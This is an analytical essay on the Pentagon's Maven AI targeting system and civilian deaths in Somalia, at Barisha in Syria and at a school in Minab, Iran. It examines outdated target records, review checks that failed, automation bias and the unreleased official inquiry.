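US Africa Command's figures can't settle the matter. In early 2020 the command maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed near El Buur on 1 April 2018. The Intercept (2020) found that the command's own internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging at least 18 civilians killed or wounded. Amnesty International's Brian Castner told The Intercept (2019) that Amnesty had interviewed 150 people about US strikes, and none had ever spoken to a Somali or American official about them. As far as he could tell, the command did not investigate on the ground. A count made without such investigations will miss many deaths, whatever software the force uses.

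Airwars' count has weaknesses too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely US actions killed between 91 and 167 civilians in nearly 19 years. The two periods in the Maven comparison have a combined minimum of 104 in four years, so the comparison probably includes incidents in which US responsibility is less certain. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, so the record-keeper changed midway through the "after" period. If the newer records are more thorough, part of the increase comes from better recording.

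Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars, and she writes that the risks of making mistakes there were lower. This was convenient for developers, but hardly anybody there would find out whether a dead man had been a fighter, so trying the software in Somalia could not produce a reliable rate of false identifications. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the reported statement contains no figures.

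### The vehicle at Barisha

Maven is now publicly known to have played a part in a disputed strike in October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer, was on his way home from an olive press in a vehicle with two friends. Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound, about 300 metres away. Maven detected the vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed Barakat's friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

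Barakat says that all three were civilians. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Outsiders therefore cannot weigh the survivor's account against whatever evidence the military has.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle, which would count as a success in a test of image recognition, as would the detection of the man in the bushes in Somalia. But the software had not established who was inside or why they were driving past. If Barakat's account is true, a more sensitive detector led to two civilian deaths without misidentifying anything. The commander had reason to worry, since a vehicle full of fighters could have reached his soldiers within a minute or two. The software alerted him to a possible target he would otherwise not have known about, during a raid, when he had very little time to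 check it.

### A thousand targets on the first day

Central Command says that it struck 1,000 targets on 28 February 2026, the opening day of the war with Iran, and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity. After the first day, the average was about 300 a day. These figures suggest that Maven's 5,000 targets a day is only the number the platform can process, although Hvylya's summary of an excerpt from Manson's book presents it as the number hit.

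A force can prepare its opening targets years ahead, so a very busy first day does not necessarily mean that planning was hasty. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Central Command maintains a target list compiled by the United States over decades and scrutinised by military lawyers. There appears to be no public official count of how many of the 1,000 targets came from existing files. If most came from that list, the 500 hours needed to check 1,000 nominations at half an hour each could have been spread over months.

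Old files have a different problem because places change. If one site in a hundred changed its use each year and nobody updated the records, about 68 of 1,000 records would be wrong after seven years. A force that prepares early and then strikes everything at once needs a second check shortly before the attack, but a sudden order leaves less time for it.

Officials describe AI's role in the campaign in general terms. Admiral Cooper of Central Command said that it helped staff process vast quantities of information quickly, while people made the final decision on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The same article cites a *Washington Post* report that Maven generated and ranked targets. According to people familiar with the Pentagon's review, staff could once spend hours preparing a proposed target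 list, which included checking that each target fitted the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, they said, Maven helped condense much of that work into minutes, as Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays from Bloomberg.

Albergotti's sources say instead that AI now mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, and helps less with fixed sites that the military already knows. The accounts are compatible if people had put the sites in a database long ago and Maven then selected and ranked entries for the opening day. That would explain why the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls the list that included the Minab school "AI-generated", while Albergotti describes a list that analysts built over decades.

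### The school at Minab

On that first day, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and its building had once been inside the compound, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

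Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. A UN-backed fact-finding mission put the toll at more than 150. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry, which gives a figure of 123 children killed. That figure excludes adults, so it doesn't contradict the other two. The difference between "more than 150" and "at least 168" may only reflect how many deaths each source could confirm.

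The site had changed long before the strike. Most of the details in the table come from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The first row is from Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A wall appears between the school and the IRGC compound |
| By about 2017 | Commercial images show walls and separate entrances |
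| 2018 | Images show brightly painted buildings, a football field and assembly areas |
| 2019 | A US intelligence analyst records changes at the site, in a system separate from the main targeting database |
| February 2026 | The main database still lists the site as an IRGC facility |

A Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times found that the school also had its own website and was active on social media. The school appeared in Iranian business listings too.

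*The New York Times* reported that targeting officials had relied on satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But commercial pictures already showed the walls and the football field by early 2019, seven years before the strike. Perhaps the officials' images were somewhat older than that, or perhaps they showed the changes and nobody recognised them. A force can fix the first problem by buying newer images, but fixing the second requires changing who or what examines them.

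### The checks that failed

At least four checks might have caught the error. The first was the analyst's 2019 note, which someone would have had to copy into the main database. The second was legal review of the target list. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have been removed from the list if anyone had identified it as a school, but a lawyer has no reason to object if the file calls it an "IRGC facility".

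Reviewers would also normally have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they commonly sent the site for closer analysis by computer vision, which can compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested this at Minab. The procedure seems backwards, because software is good at detecting small changes between two images but would examine a site only after a person had noticed something odd.

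The fourth check was the job of the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams, who map where civilians are and work out ways to attack that are less dangerous to them. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, according to officials quoted by Zee News.

Some Central Command staff had apparently also expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence, officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg. If so, this was a form of automation bias in which people miss a problem because the software doesn't alert them to it. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for data quality or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. People familiar with its contracts agree that the government is responsible for the data. That may well settle who was responsible under the contracts, but it also means that some staff were relying on a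 check that nobody had agreed to provide.

### Human failure or too little time

Two explanations have circulated since March. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who compile target lists. They said AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information, and that a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented the strike. Officials quoted by *The New York Times* also called the mistake "human error in wartime" and thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

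Bloomberg's later account puts more emphasis on speed. Citing more than two dozen current and former officials, Bloomberg reported that the administration's order for an overwhelming air assault left less time to finalise targets, and that excessive reliance on Maven and cuts in civilian-protection staff made matters worse. Its sources had more direct knowledge of the inquiry than Albergotti's, which is a reason to prefer its account, but they were also anonymous, and some may have had their own decisions to defend.

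The database had been wrong for at least six years before the war, so the pace of wartime targeting did not create the error. An extra week for review would not have helped if the reviewers had spent it rereading the same file and looking at the same picture. They needed a different source of evidence, and the internet was a quick one to check. At five minutes each, searching online for what stood at 1,000 sites would take about 83 hours, or one shift for ten or eleven people. A staff could do that even on short notice if a rule required it.

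But the tempo probably made it less likely that anyone would think of it. A reviewer who has two minutes per target, rather than half an hour, can confirm that the coordinates match but is less likely to wonder why a barracks has a football field with painted walls around it. The order also determined how many old records the force would act on at once. If 99.9 per cent of its records were right, there would be on average one wrong record among 1,000 targets and 13 among 13,000.

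That calculation can't be reversed to find the campaign's error rate, since Minab became known because so many children died there. A missile strike on an empty warehouse wrongly listed as an arms depot may go unnoticed.

An AI system that compared recent images of every site and searched public sources would have prevented the strike. Maven, as Central Command used it in February, evidently did not do this for Minab, or did it without result. The human-failure account is therefore a good argument for building such a check, but it does little to defend how the staff used the software they had. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, warned in the same article of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review".

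### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon opened its investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. CNN later reported that the US military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from Crust News, a site openly hostile to the administration, relays an October Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the investigation report would not be released before the midterm elections of 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since.

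There is therefore no published official finding on AI's role in the strike. The House Democrats' 12 March letter to Hegseth also asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Days earlier, 46 Senate Democrats had sent a similar request about the strike. The leaked accounts suggest that Maven helped to process a list on which the school appeared as a military site, but they do not show that software selected the school independently.

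The administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the missiles were American. The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was indiscriminate and a war crime. This standard of proof is lower than the one a criminal court would apply. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

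### Fewer checkers and more targets

The civilian harm teams were part of an effort that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin formalised in a 2022 action plan on preventing and responding to civilian harm. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* quotes Lauren Spink, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, who thinks AI could help armed forces improve their record on civilian harm. She could be right, because software can speed up the slow work of mapping schools and hospitals across a country. But someone has to keep the map accurate, and before the Pentagon began striking hundreds of targets a day, it had cut the staff who did this kind of work.

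A small team could still have reviewed the opening target list if it had started early. Ten specialists dividing up 1,000 targets, at two hours each, would need 25 eight-hour days. That is manageable for a list that has existed for years, but not if the review starts after the order to attack.

The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues that AI tends to produce more targets, but not necessarily more accurate targeting. The 13,000 targets struck in Iran are consistent with AI producing more targets. Testing whether it also makes targeting more accurate would require an independent check of a random sample of those targets, including those nobody has complained about.

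Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already identified some anomalies. These may be trivial discrepancies in spelling or dates, or they may point to other sites like the one in Minab. Knowing which would show how unusual the Minab record was. In February, such a function could have found the analyst's 2019 note only if someone had connected Maven to the system that held it.
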